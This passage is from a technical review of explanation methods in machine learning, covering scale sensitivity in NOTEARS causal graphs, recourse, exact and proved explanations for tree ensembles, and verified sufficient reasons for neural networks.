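NOTEARS gives every edge a direction, and its squared error can favour one of two equivalent graphs. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that for two variables the favoured direction depends on which has the larger variance. The error for an arrow from X to Y is the variance of X plus the part of Y's variance that X doesn't explain. This total is smaller when the arrow runs from the variable with less variance to the one with more.

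Within one class of the two-feature example, both features have variance 1, and each leaves 0.36 of the other's variance unexplained. Doubling a feature's values, as a change of units might, multiplies its variance by four:

| Units | Error with arrow from X1 to X2 | Error with arrow from X2 to X1 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.36 | 1.36 | Tie |
| X1 values doubled | 4.36 | 2.44 | X2 to X1 |
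| X2 values doubled | 2.44 | 4.36 | X1 to X2 |

The squared error identifies the true graph if the noise in every variable has the same variance. But nobody can know in advance whether real data meet this condition, and changing a variable's units can violate it.

NOTEARS did well in its original tests because the variances in simulated data usually indicate which way the arrows point. Variation in the causes passes to the effect, which also has variation of its own, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues measured this with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with less variance to one with more. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, where 0.5 would be chance. A crude method that sorted the variables by variance and then ran regressions matched NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse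 and failed to recover even the equivalence class. On the immune cell data, varsortability was only 0.57.

Kaiser and Sipos (2021) independently found the same problem in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*. In their four-variable example, NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original scales but reversed an arrow after rescaling, while LiNGAM found the right graph both times. They showed that rescaling can produce any order of the variables. They also pointed out that Zheng and colleagues never claimed the arrows were causal, although many later papers treated them as causal.

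*Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2024) replaces the squared error used in NOTEARS with a likelihood and a carefully chosen penalty. Under standard assumptions, the best solution identifies the correct equivalence class, and ordinary gradient-based optimisers can search for it. This deals with the scoring problem but doesn't determine the direction of arrows that can point either way within the class.

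Newer tests of the original method support the criticism. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), NOTEARS graphs of 10 variables were on average 18.0 changes away from the true graph when the data's scales were altered, compared with 2.3 when values were missing. On the altered scales, NOTEARS did worse than GES, a score-based search, and PC, which tests for conditional independence. Nonlinear relatives of NOTEARS also got worse but still usually beat both. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) found that NOTEARS and similar methods beat PC and GES on raw simulated data, which had a varsortability of 0.96. Rescaling the data lowered its varsortability to 0.52 and did not change the graphs from PC and GES.

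Liao and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the diabetes features first. If they didn't, the units influenced the directions of the arrows. Recording age in months instead of years would multiply its variance by 144 and make it more likely to receive arrows, although none of the other features can cause a person's age. If they did rescale, the variances were all equal and carried no information about direction.

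Which parents the cap keeps may also depend on units. In the same regression, age has a twelfth of the weight when measured in months rather than years, so it could drop out of a feature's two strongest parents. Deleting an arrow can change the predictions, unlike reversing one within an equivalence class. In the two-feature example, removing the arrow moved a case from class 0 to class 1. The 18-arrow and 12-arrow networks are therefore different classifiers, and they can give the same patient different sufficient reasons and counterfactuals.

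### Learning the graph again

Liao and colleagues learned one 18-arrow graph, and the paper doesn't report how much it would change with slightly different patients. In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) tested for this kind of change on 23 data sets about software. They repeatedly left out a random 10% of the cases, learned a new graph, and compared it with the first. They measured overlap as the number of arrows two graphs share, divided by the number of distinct arrows across both. Two 18-arrow graphs that share 15 arrows would have an overlap of 0.71.

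| Data | PC | GES | FCI | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software defects | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Software configuration | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Project management | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The FCI algorithm is a version of the PC algorithm that allows for unmeasured causes. When Hulse and colleagues applied two algorithms to the same data, the median overlap between the resulting graphs was only 0.25. In one project, the graph for an early release had a path from bugs to lines of code, while the graph for a later release had lines of code causing bugs.

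Hulse and colleagues tested neither NOTEARS nor medical records, so these results don't transfer directly to the diabetes data. The measure also counts a reversed arrow as two different arrows, so some of the instability may come from arrows that could point either way. Reversing those arrows would affect how people read the graph but not what it predicts.

The number of arrows also varies widely. For one set of health survey data, *Learning Bayesian networks from demographic and health survey data* (2019) reports graphs with 38 to 111 arrows, depending on the algorithm. Limiting each variable to three connections reduced one graph from 106 arrows to 41.

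*Distance Metrics for Measuring Joint Dependence with Application to Causal Inference* (2017) compared 48 candidate graphs for five of the Pima variables, and different statistical tests selected different graphs. The researchers used only women with no zero values, because zeros in these data seem to stand for missing measurements. Liao and colleagues don't mention the zeros. A program that treats them as real readings can find a dependence between two features just because the same women were missing both measurements.

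An analyst can report how often each arrow appears when the program learns the graph from many resamples of the data. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) cites earlier work in which these frequencies were generally well calibrated for one algorithm, so that an arrow found in 80% of resamples was right about 80% of the time. A high frequency would be less reassuring for NOTEARS, because every resample uses the same measurement units, and an arrow whose direction depends on those units could appear in nearly all of them.

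### Changing the prediction and changing the outcome

The direction of an arrow matters most when someone acts on an explanation. Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a counterfactual describes where a person needs to get to but not how to get there. They propose recommending interventions instead. An intervention sets one variable from outside, which changes that variable's effects but not its causes. The best recommendation is the easiest set of actions whose consequences change the decision.

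In the two-feature example, the person at (0, 0) needs X1 to reach 0.5. If X1 causes X2, raising X2 leaves X1 unchanged. If X2 causes X1, raising X2 by 0.625 is enough, because X1 then rises by 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The two graphs make the same predictions for everyone, so fitting a conditional Gaussian classifier to the data can't provide the causal knowledge that Karimi and colleagues' method needs.

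In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup object that an intervention can win acceptance without improving the condition that the classifier is meant to predict. Recommending such an intervention helps people game the classifier, and the objection also applies to Karimi and colleagues' method. König and colleagues would recommend only actions that are likely to improve the real outcome, which again requires correct causal knowledge.

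*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. Advice to do this can stop working once enough people follow it. Suppose 80% of people with several accounts repay their loans, compared with 40% of people with few, and a bank requires 70%. If 100 people with few accounts open dummy ones and join 100 who already had several, the combined group repays at a rate of 60%. After retraining its model, the bank rejects all 200, including those who already had several accounts. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, models that accounted for causal effects gave people less incentive to manipulate features in this way.

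*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Applicants may follow a recommendation and still be rejected, because their own actions change the data used to train the next model. The paper advises lenders and other decision-makers against standard counterfactuals and the kind of recourse proposed by Karimi and colleagues, but recommendations aimed at real improvement can remain valid under a wide range of conditions.

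A conditional Gaussian classifier has particular trouble representing improvement in the disease itself, because its arrows can run from the disease to the features but not the other way. If we read those arrows as causes, every counterfactual would change the prediction without changing the diabetes, although in reality losing weight may well lower a person's risk.

### What experts can correct

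Liao and colleagues' main defence is that they don't claim to capture real causes. By causality they mean "structural dependencies among features", not the effects of interventions. But they also write in their abstract that the graph encodes "potential causal relations", and they present counterfactuals as a basis for action in areas such as credit. A reader who sees an arrow next to advice will probably read the arrow as causal. If the claim is only about dependence, the graph would be more accurate with plain lines in place of the arrows that could point either way.

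The second defence is that experts can inspect a graph and correct it. *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (2026), a study of urban traffic, let analysts forbid arrows that make no sense, such as one from traffic density to weather, and require others. The program relearned the graph on 20 resamples and scored each arrow by how often it appeared. Hulse and colleagues also caught the path from bugs to lines of code because they could see it and knew enough about software to suspect the data. The outputs of a neural network alone would not have shown them such a path.

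For the diabetes data, a doctor could forbid all arrows into age, as BayesACE's developers did with some arrows in their network of counties. The direction of an arrow between glucose and insulin is harder to decide, because each affects the other in the body but a graph without cycles can have an arrow in only one direction. Expert opinion isn't always accepted as a standard. Hulse and colleagues report that a journal or conference rejected one of their papers partly because it compared learned graphs with ones that PhD students had drawn.

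If an expert corrects the graph by reversing an arrow, and the new graph is in the same equivalence class, the refitted model makes the same predictions and only the interpretation of the graph improves. Adding or deleting an arrow can change the predictions, so the classifier's accuracy has to be checked again. Readers of Liao and colleagues' paper can't make either kind of correction because they can't see which 18 arrows NOTEARS produced.

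## What can be verified in random forests and boosted trees

Random forests and boosted trees learn only to predict the class. They contain no graph of how the features depend on one another, so they can't have wrong arrows. Each tree is a list of simple tests, and researchers have used this structure to prove facts about individual predictions, although Liao and colleagues class these models as black boxes.

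A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests, such as whether income is above $50,000, until it reaches a leaf that holds an answer. A random forest contains many trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Some versions output the most common answer among the trees, and others average the probabilities in the leaves. Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The leaves hold scores, and adding the scores from the leaves a case reaches to a starting value gives the log-odds of the class.

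### Shapley values from two trees

SHAP, the most popular way to explain such models, gives each feature its Shapley value:

average over all orders of [v(S plus the feature) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features that come earlier in the order, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

Suppose a boosted model decides on loans based on whether applicants have a steady job and whether they own a home. Every applicant's score starts at −3. Tree A tests for a job and then for a home, and adds 6 for applicants with both and 0 for everyone else. Tree B adds 0.5 for homeowners and subtracts 0.5 for others. An applicant with both scores −3 + 6 + 0.5 = 3.5 and gets the loan, while everyone else scores below zero and is refused. The training data contain six people: two with both, two with neither, one with only a job and one with only a home.

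To find v(S), a program needs a rule for the unknown features. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee published in 2018, applies its rule inside each tree. At a test of a known feature, it follows the applicant's branch. At a test of an unknown feature, it averages the two branches, weighted by how many training cases went each way. For the applicant with both, this gives:

| Known features | Tree A | Tree B | Total, including −3 |
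|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Job | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Home | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job and home | 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The job adds 2 to the total if it becomes known first and 3 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The home adds 1.5 if known first and 2.5 if known second, so its value is 2. Together they account for the difference between the average score of −1 and the applicant's 3.5. In large ensembles, TreeSHAP computes the same averages without going through every order. It can treat each tree separately because Shapley values add up across trees.

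If tree A tests for a home before a job, with the same scores at the end, no applicant's prediction changes, but TreeSHAP now gives the job 1.5 and the home 3. In the original tree, TreeSHAP uses the fact that two of the three people with jobs own homes, but not the fact that two of the three homeowners have jobs. In the reordered tree, it uses the second fact but not the first.

The example extends one from Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, who used the same six cases to show that TreeSHAP can give an unknown value a weight of 1/2 when its conditional probability is 2/3. Other rules for the unknown features give other results:

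| Rule for unknown features | Job | Home |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, job tested first | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| TreeSHAP, home tested first | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Features treated as independent | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Correlations in the six cases kept | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Each row is exact under its own rule, and anyone with the trees and the six cases can recompute it. The third row adds up to 5 because treating the features as independent also lowers the average score to −1.5. Which feature gets more credit depends on the rule and, with TreeSHAP, also on the order of the tests.

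### When exact values take too long

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for tree ensembles, because the chance of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the averages add up across trees.

For naive Bayes and logistic regression, the same problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Lemaire and Clérot's exact formula for naive Bayes is consistent with this result because it explains the log-odds, which are a sum, while the result is about the probability. Similarly, the easy calculation for boosted trees explains their total score. Explaining their probability exactly is also hard, because a boosted model whose trees each test one yes-or-no feature is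 a logistic regression.

Real features are rarely independent, but Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP values becomes intractable when even the simplest Bayesian network is used to model the correlations. They assumed that the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, and they explained a trivial model that outputs the value of the variable at the top of the network. Deciding whether that variable's SHAP value is above a given threshold is NP-hard.

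The proof uses the partition problem, as Shih and colleagues' proof about decision diagrams did. Each number in the list gets a feature, and the weights are so large that the top variable is almost certainly true if the known features' numbers add up to more than half the total, and almost certainly false otherwise. If the list can't be split into two groups with equal sums, then for any set of features, either that set or the remaining features add up to more than half the total, and the SHAP value is almost exactly 1/2. If the list can be split equally, neither group adds up to more than half, and the SHAP value is higher. For the list 1, 2, 3, it is about 7/12.

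With many features, a program would have to approximate, and the result would no longer describe either the model or the distribution exactly. Using the training cases as the distribution doesn't help, because Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that this version is also #P-hard. A fast correction of TreeSHAP is therefore unlikely to give the values in the last row of the table for every ensemble.

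### Proving a sufficient reason

Sufficient reasons avoid these difficulties because they don't involve a distribution. In the loan example, the only sufficient reason for the approval is the job and the home together, whether tree A tests the job or the home first.

In a larger ensemble, a program can prove that a reason guarantees the prediction by using a SAT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of logical statements or proves that none exist. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) translates each path of a random forest into a statement about how the tree votes, adds a statement that the forest predicts a different class, and fixes the features in the proposed reason. Any case that satisfies all of these statements is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that there is none, the reason guarantees the prediction. To shorten the reason,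 the program frees features one at a time, as it would for a conditional Gaussian classifier.

Their small example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease. For a patient with blocked arteries, chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70, two trees vote yes and one votes no, so the forest predicts heart disease. Blocked arteries and chest pain are a sufficient reason for this prediction, so no change in circulation or weight could alter it.

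Izza and Marques-Silva also proved that a fast method for checking reasons is unlikely to exist for all forests. A forest can predict "yes" whenever at least one of ten conditions holds if each condition has its own tree and nine more trees always vote yes. One true condition then gives ten yes votes out of 19. Forests can therefore represent any formula of this kind, and checking reasons for such formulas is already known to be hard. Exact SHAP values for a forest's share of votes are easy to compute if the features are independent, but the same construction shows that exact values for its majority decision are #P-hard to compute.

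In practice, the solver usually took a fraction of a second per explanation on forests of realistic size, and on average it was more than ten times as fast as Anchor.

Trees have an advantage over conditional Gaussian classifiers here because they only compare a measurement with thresholds, so all values between two neighbouring thresholds have the same effect. The solver can cover every possible blood pressure by checking a limited number of intervals, and nobody has to choose lower and upper bounds.

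Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, tested how often two tools finish within 100 seconds. One uses a SAT solver, and the other uses answer set programming, in which the user writes logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. The ensembles had 100 trees, each at most six tests deep, and the cases came from 20 data sets.

| One explanation per case | SAT-based tool | Answer set programming |
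|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason, random forest | 100% | 57.7% |
| Minimal set of conditions to change, random forest | 60.8% | 100% |
| Majority reason, random forest | 100% | 98.7% |
| Tree-specific reason, boosted trees | 100% | 20.8% |

The last two rows cover reasons that are easier to check but may be longer than necessary. A majority reason fixes the individual votes of more than half the trees. Checking a tree-specific reason means adding up the worst score each boosted tree could give, even if no single case could produce all those scores. For example, suppose one tree gives homeowners +2 and others −1, while another gives homeowners −1 and others +2. The total is always +1, so no feature needs fixing. But the two worst scores total −2, so a tree-specific reason would include homeownership. It would still guarantee the prediction, but it would wrongly suggest that owning a home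 made a difference.

Finding every explanation was much harder. The SAT-based tool listed all the majority reasons in only 0.4% of cases, and the other tool did so in 6.4%. In the Adult census cases it finished, the other tool found an average of about 72,000 majority reasons, each with about 77 conditions.

### A circuit for the whole forest

In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche compile a random forest into class formulas like those for Bayesian networks, whereas a SAT solver has to start again for each question.

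The main difficulty is expressing the majority vote. They use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of steps that each compare two inputs and put the larger one first. If the inputs are only true or false, the larger is "a or b" and the smaller is "a and b". After sorting, the second output is true exactly when at least two inputs are. For three trees with votes a, b and c, that output is equivalent to

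(a and b) or (c and (a or b))

These circuits are quick to build. Forests of 15 to 100 trees took at most 7.1 seconds, and forests of 1,000 trees took at most five and a half minutes. But extracting the reasons for a decision quickly requires a more restricted kind of circuit, and building that took much longer:

| Data | Features | Trees | Accuracy | Time per class (seconds) | Nodes per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
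| Iris | 4 | 100 | 95% | 3.9 | 119 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 83% | 455 | 581,795 |
| Thyroid disease | 21 | 100 | 97% | 2,228 | 293,176 |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 100% | 3,155 | 2,560,011 |

The trees were at most four tests deep, and on some data sets the forests had as few as nine trees. The method is therefore far from handling the largest ensembles in use.

Once the circuit exists, computing explanations is usually fast. On 13 of the 19 data sets, listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision took less than 0.04 seconds on average. Ionosphere was the slowest, with 761 reasons per decision and an average time of 77 seconds.

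The circuits also give the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse a decision. The average was below two on every data set, even ionosphere, which has 34 features. The count allows each feature to change by any amount, so a low average doesn't mean that a small measurement error could reverse a decision.

### How much confidence a reason guarantees

The same kind of encoding can show a boosted model's minimum confidence whenever a reason holds. The program finds the total score closest to zero instead of checking whether the prediction can change. Chagas and colleagues illustrate this with two trees that separate one species of iris from the others. A petal width of 1.9 fixes the second tree's score at −2, while the first tree gives −3 or −1 depending on petal length. The total is −5 or −3, so petal width alone guarantees at least 95% confidence in the species.

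In real data the guarantees were weaker. The model was 98% confident about one person in the Adult data, but a sufficient reason with five features guaranteed only 51%. Another reason, with six features, guaranteed 89%. It replaced age and occupation with marital status, working hours and capital losses, so adding features to the first reason would not have produced it. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the data set and class, the program found a reason that had no more features than the original but guaranteed more.

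On the Spambase emails, raising the average guarantee for one class from 52% to 89% lengthened the reasons from 13.3 features to 19.1. A reader would have to take in a reason 44% longer, though Chagas and colleagues call such increases modest because six more features are about 10% of the 57 available. They don't report how many trees the models had or how long the calculations took.

### The nearest counterfactual

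Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, used integer programming to find the smallest change to a case that reverses an ensemble's prediction. They encoded the tests, the path through each tree and the required class as constraints, and minimised the distance from the original. For hundreds of trees and more than 50 features, this took a few seconds.

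A person who acts on a counterfactual may change more than they need to unless the search method guarantees that no nearer counterfactual exists. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* that faster methods without this guarantee can recommend changes more than ten times as large as necessary, and that the errors can burden some people more than others.

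Khouna and colleagues replaced integer programming with constraint programming, which works by ruling out values that can't be part of a solution. For each numerical feature, their program chooses one of the intervals between thresholds and uses the distance to its nearest edge, so it never searches through exact values. With 100 trees, each at most five tests deep, both methods found the best counterfactual and proved it was the best within 15 minutes in more than 99% of cases, and constraint programming was usually faster. For forests in which each tree casts a single vote, a method based on SAT solving was faster still, but it slowed down badly when the trees contributed numerical scores.

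The nearest counterfactual may still describe a very unusual case. To prevent this, both methods can add an isolation forest, a separate model that splits the data at random and treats cases that take few splits to isolate as outliers. The table shows the median times of the new method for forests that average probabilities:

| Data | Features | Plausible without the constraint | Time without it (seconds) | Time with it (seconds) |
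|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 7 | 18% | 1.6 | 18.5 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 22% | 1.9 | 16.5 |
| Adult | 11 | 96% | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Spambase | 57 | 50% | 11.6 | 43.4 |

On the seeds data, more than four in five of the nearest counterfactuals were outliers by this standard. Parmentier and Vidal reported that the constraint didn't slow their method significantly, but in the newer tests it made the method 1.7 to 5.3 times slower. The newer figures include the time to set up the problem, which may explain part of the difference.

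These counterfactuals have no safety margin, because the best one lies at the edge of an interval. Requiring a margin makes the search much harder. When Maragno and colleagues required one in boosted trees, they were left with unfinished searches. Khouna and colleagues leave robustness to future work.

### How far "black box" fits

Nobody can read a large ensemble as a whole. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, calculate that 500 boosted trees, each six tests deep, contain 32,000 rules. They quote Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, as giving the method an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

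Explanations of an ensemble can be verified against the model. An auditor with access to the trees can prove that certain features settle a decision, that the decision has at least a given confidence, or that no smaller change would reverse it. Liao and colleagues' objection still applies to methods that only sample inputs and outputs, and when companies keep their trees secret. It also applies when a proof takes too long, but conditional Gaussian classifiers have that problem too.

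A tree ensemble doesn't describe how the features of the people or things it classifies are related. It may test age and blood pressure on the same path because together they help predict heart disease, but this doesn't show whether older patients tend to have higher blood pressure. A conditional Gaussian classifier represents that relationship with an arrow and a weight. It also gives a density for every case, so it can flag an unlikely counterfactual without a separate outlier detector, and a reader can find the regression that makes the case unusual. The isolation forest only scores how unusual the whole case is.

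This is an advantage if the graph describes the data well, but users of an ensemble can get much of it by fitting a Bayesian network to the same features and using it alongside the trees. The ensemble would still make the prediction and the network could show that a recommended change was implausible, but users would have two models to check.

A small set of rules may also replace the ensemble. Liu and colleagues predicted household income from a survey of 4,000 people. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees explained 55% of the variation in new data, ten rules extracted from it explained 50%, and a single small tree explained 28%. This partly supports Rudin's view that people can have both accuracy and interpretability. The ten rules don't faithfully explain the ensemble's predictions, but someone who accepts the small loss of accuracy can predict with them instead.

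### Accuracy

*Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing* (2025) acknowledges that leading methods such as random forests typically outperform Bayesian network classifiers. One reason is that the networks often estimate probabilities from very few cases. For example, if the training data include only two diabetic patients in a certain age group, and both have high glucose, the usual estimate is that 100% of diabetic patients in that age group have high glucose.

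Smoothing pulls such an estimate towards the figure for a larger group. If 70% of all diabetic patients have high glucose, and the program gives that figure the weight of eight patients, the estimate becomes (2 + 8 × 0.7) / 10 = 76%. The graph doesn't change, so it is just as easy to read.

*Accurate parameter estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (2017) found that random forests were generally more accurate than the networks when the networks used simpler smoothing. With a more sophisticated version of this idea, the networks beat random forests on more data sets than they lost, even when they were only TANs. The 2025 method is meant to achieve similar results with less computation, and its developers also report that it is competitive with random forests.

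The 2017 comparison may favor the networks, because the researchers divided continuous features into intervals before training either model. A random forest normally chooses its own thresholds, so dividing the features beforehand removed one of its strengths. The researchers say they aren't suggesting that Bayesian networks should replace random forests. Combining many networks, as a forest combines many trees, might improve accuracy further, but readers would have many graphs to interpret instead of one.

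In May 2026, Khouna and colleagues still described tree ensembles as among the strongest predictors for many tasks with tabular data. For categorical data, the results on smoothing probability tables seem to show only a small gap between tree ensembles and Bayesian network classifiers. These results don't apply to conditional Gaussian classifiers with only continuous features, which have no such tables.

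## Sampled, proved and built-in explanations of neural networks

A decision tree compares its inputs with thresholds one at a time, whereas each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. In the most common design, called ReLU, the unit outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The outputs feed the next layer of units. Every step is simple arithmetic, but an image classifier can contain hundreds of thousands of units, and changing one pixel can switch many of them on or off.

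### LIME and saliency maps

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does not need access to the network's units. It makes random changes to a case, runs the network on each altered version, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), methods such as LIME and SHAP assume that the network is nearly linear around the case.

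A small network shows what happens when it isn't. Suppose it has two inputs and computes the score

|x1| + 0.2·x2 − 1

Two ReLU units are enough to produce |x1|, because one can output x1 when x1 is positive and the other can output −x1 when x1 is negative. The network predicts "yes" if the score is above zero. For a case at (0, 0), the score is −1, so the network predicts "no".

If LIME samples x1 at −2, 0 and 2 without changing x2, the scores are 1, −1 and 1. The best straight line through them is flat if the two outer samples have equal weight. LIME therefore gives x1 a coefficient of zero and x2 a coefficient of 0.2, which wrongly suggests that only x2 matters. Moving x1 by just over 1 in either direction would change the prediction, whereas x2 would have to rise above 5. The line's poor fit would warn a careful user here, but with hundreds of inputs the overall fit can be good even if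 it misses a bend in the score along one of them.

A saliency map highlights the pixels where a tiny change would alter the score most. A program can compute these rates of change (the gradient) exactly from the weights, without sampling. But the gradient can change abruptly between almost identical images. For example, if a network's score is the brightness of the brighter of two pixels, only that pixel affects the score. When the brightnesses change from 0.51 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.51, the score stays at 0.51, but all the highlighting moves from the first pixel to the second.

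*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) shows that, for real image classifiers, changes too small for people to notice can move the regions highlighted in a saliency map while the predicted label stays the same. The maps from before and after the change can both be correct, since each gives the model's rates of change at one input, but it is a mistake to read either as the reason for the prediction.

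### Putting sampled reasons to the test

Like Anchor, SIS (sufficient input subsets) uses sampling to look for pixels that are enough for the prediction. Bassan and colleagues tested 100 explanations from each method on each of three data sets with a verifier, a program that proves facts about a network. They checked whether the prediction could change if the chosen pixels stayed fixed and every other pixel's value changed by up to a stated amount.

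| Data | Anchor: sufficient | Anchor: time | SIS: sufficient | SIS: time | Proved reasons: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25% | 0.6 seconds | 22% | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 1.2 seconds | 0% | 9 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17% | 0.1 seconds | 6% | 1.6 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The proved reasons in the last column come from Bassan and colleagues' own method and are always sufficient.

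This test is stricter than the one Anchor is meant to pass, because an Anchor explanation only has to make it very probable that the prediction stays the same. A similar caution applies to *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), which replaced the background of each Anchor explanation with other images. On the digits, 85% of explanations held for all of 10 replacements, but only 37% held for all of 1,000. Even an explanation that holds for 99% of replacements has only a 37% chance of holding for 100 of them in a row. The results don't show that Anchor falls short of its own standard, but a reader who takes its explanations as guarantees will usually be wrong.

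### Proof within a stated distance

VeriX finds a sufficient reason that holds near the original image. The pixels in the reason keep their values, each of the others may change by up to a distance ε, and the verifier proves that no combination of such changes alters the prediction. The choice of ε matters a great deal. These are the shortest reasons for "no" in the two-input network at (0, 0):

| Largest change allowed | Inputs that must stay fixed |
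|---|---|
| 0.8 | None |
| 0.9 | Either x1 or x2 |
| 2 | x1 |
| 6 | Both |

At a distance of 2, the only input that must stay fixed is the one to which LIME gave a coefficient of zero.

To prove a reason, a verifier calculates how far each unit's output can range. For example, the claim might be that fixing x2 is enough at a distance of 0.9. With x1 between −0.9 and 0.9, each of the two units behind |x1| outputs between 0 and 0.9. Adding the two maximums gives a score of up to 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, which is above zero, so this calculation doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The two units can't both be positive, but the calculation doesn't account for this.

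The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x1 is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and the score is at most −0.1. If x1 is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the score is again at most −0.1. The prediction is "no" in both cases, which completes the proof. In a large network, the verifier may have to split on many units, and each split can double the number of cases. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

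VeriX frees the pixels one at a time, as solvers do for tree ensembles, and keeps a pixel if freeing it could change the prediction. In that case, the verifier supplies an altered image that the network labels differently, so each of these pixels has its own counterfactual. VeriX also keeps a pixel if the verifier runs out of time. The kept pixels are still a sufficient reason for the prediction, but there may be more of them than necessary.

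The order in which the method checks pixels also affects the size of a reason. When Wu and colleagues started with the pixels that had the least effect on the network's confidence, reasons for the digits averaged 181 of 784 pixels, compared with 294 in a random order. Each reason took about three minutes to compute at a distance of 5% of the brightness range. Reasons for traffic signs took 14 minutes each at a distance of only 0.5%.

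VeriX's explanation for a handwritten "2" included dark pixels to the left and in the middle of the image as well as the white strokes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network needs those dark pixels to rule out a "0" or a "3". A person asked to mark the important parts of the digit would probably mark only the strokes.

### Larger networks and faster proofs

Bassan and colleagues prove explanations faster by merging units that behave alike. In their toy example, a network scores two classes at 15 and 46 for the inputs (0, 1, 1). If the first input can be anything from 0 to 1, the scores range over 15–22 and 46–55, so fixing the other two inputs guarantees the second class. Merging three hidden units into one widens the ranges to 12–28 and 31–59. They still don't overlap, so the proof on the smaller network also holds for the original.

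With only the third input fixed, the merged network gives the ranges 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap. The program then splits one of the merged units and gets 8–22 and 37–55, which don't overlap, and this is enough for a proof. On real networks, this approach cut the time by 36% to 56%.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea close to the sorting method for naive Bayes. For each rival class, the program finds a linear upper bound on the rival's lead over the predicted class. Each pixel then has a fixed maximum loss, and the program can free many pixels at once as long as their losses don't add up to a change of class. With two classes, sorting the losses gives the largest set of pixels that can be freed under this bound. With more than two, finding that set is NP-hard, so the program uses a shortcut.

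On one traffic-sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds to find reasons averaging 322 pixels, while an improved version of VeriX took 185 seconds and kept 338. On another, FAME was again much faster, but its reasons were longer (333 pixels compared with 313). The linear functions overstate some losses, so FAME can keep pixels that a slower verifier would free. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first proved explanations for a residual network, a deeper design in which signals can skip layers.

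De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, went up to a network with 17.2 million parameters. Their results show how quickly the cost grows:

| ReLU units | Digits: pixels in the reason | Digits: time | Objects: pixels in the reason | Objects: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 of 784 | 48 seconds | 204 of 1,024 | 14 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 255 of 784 | 10 minutes | 462 of 1,024 | 19 minutes |
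| About 230,000 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

The last row averages only three images per data set. The allowed distance also increased down the table, especially for the objects, which accounts for some of the growth in the reasons.

A reason that contains 457 of 784 pixels explains little. De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample, 207 on average, from the 249 for which it ran out of time. To find more counterexamples, their program lets the undecided pixels vary in later checks. The usual method holds them fixed. On the same network, it took four hours per digit and seven hours per object, and found no counterexamples.

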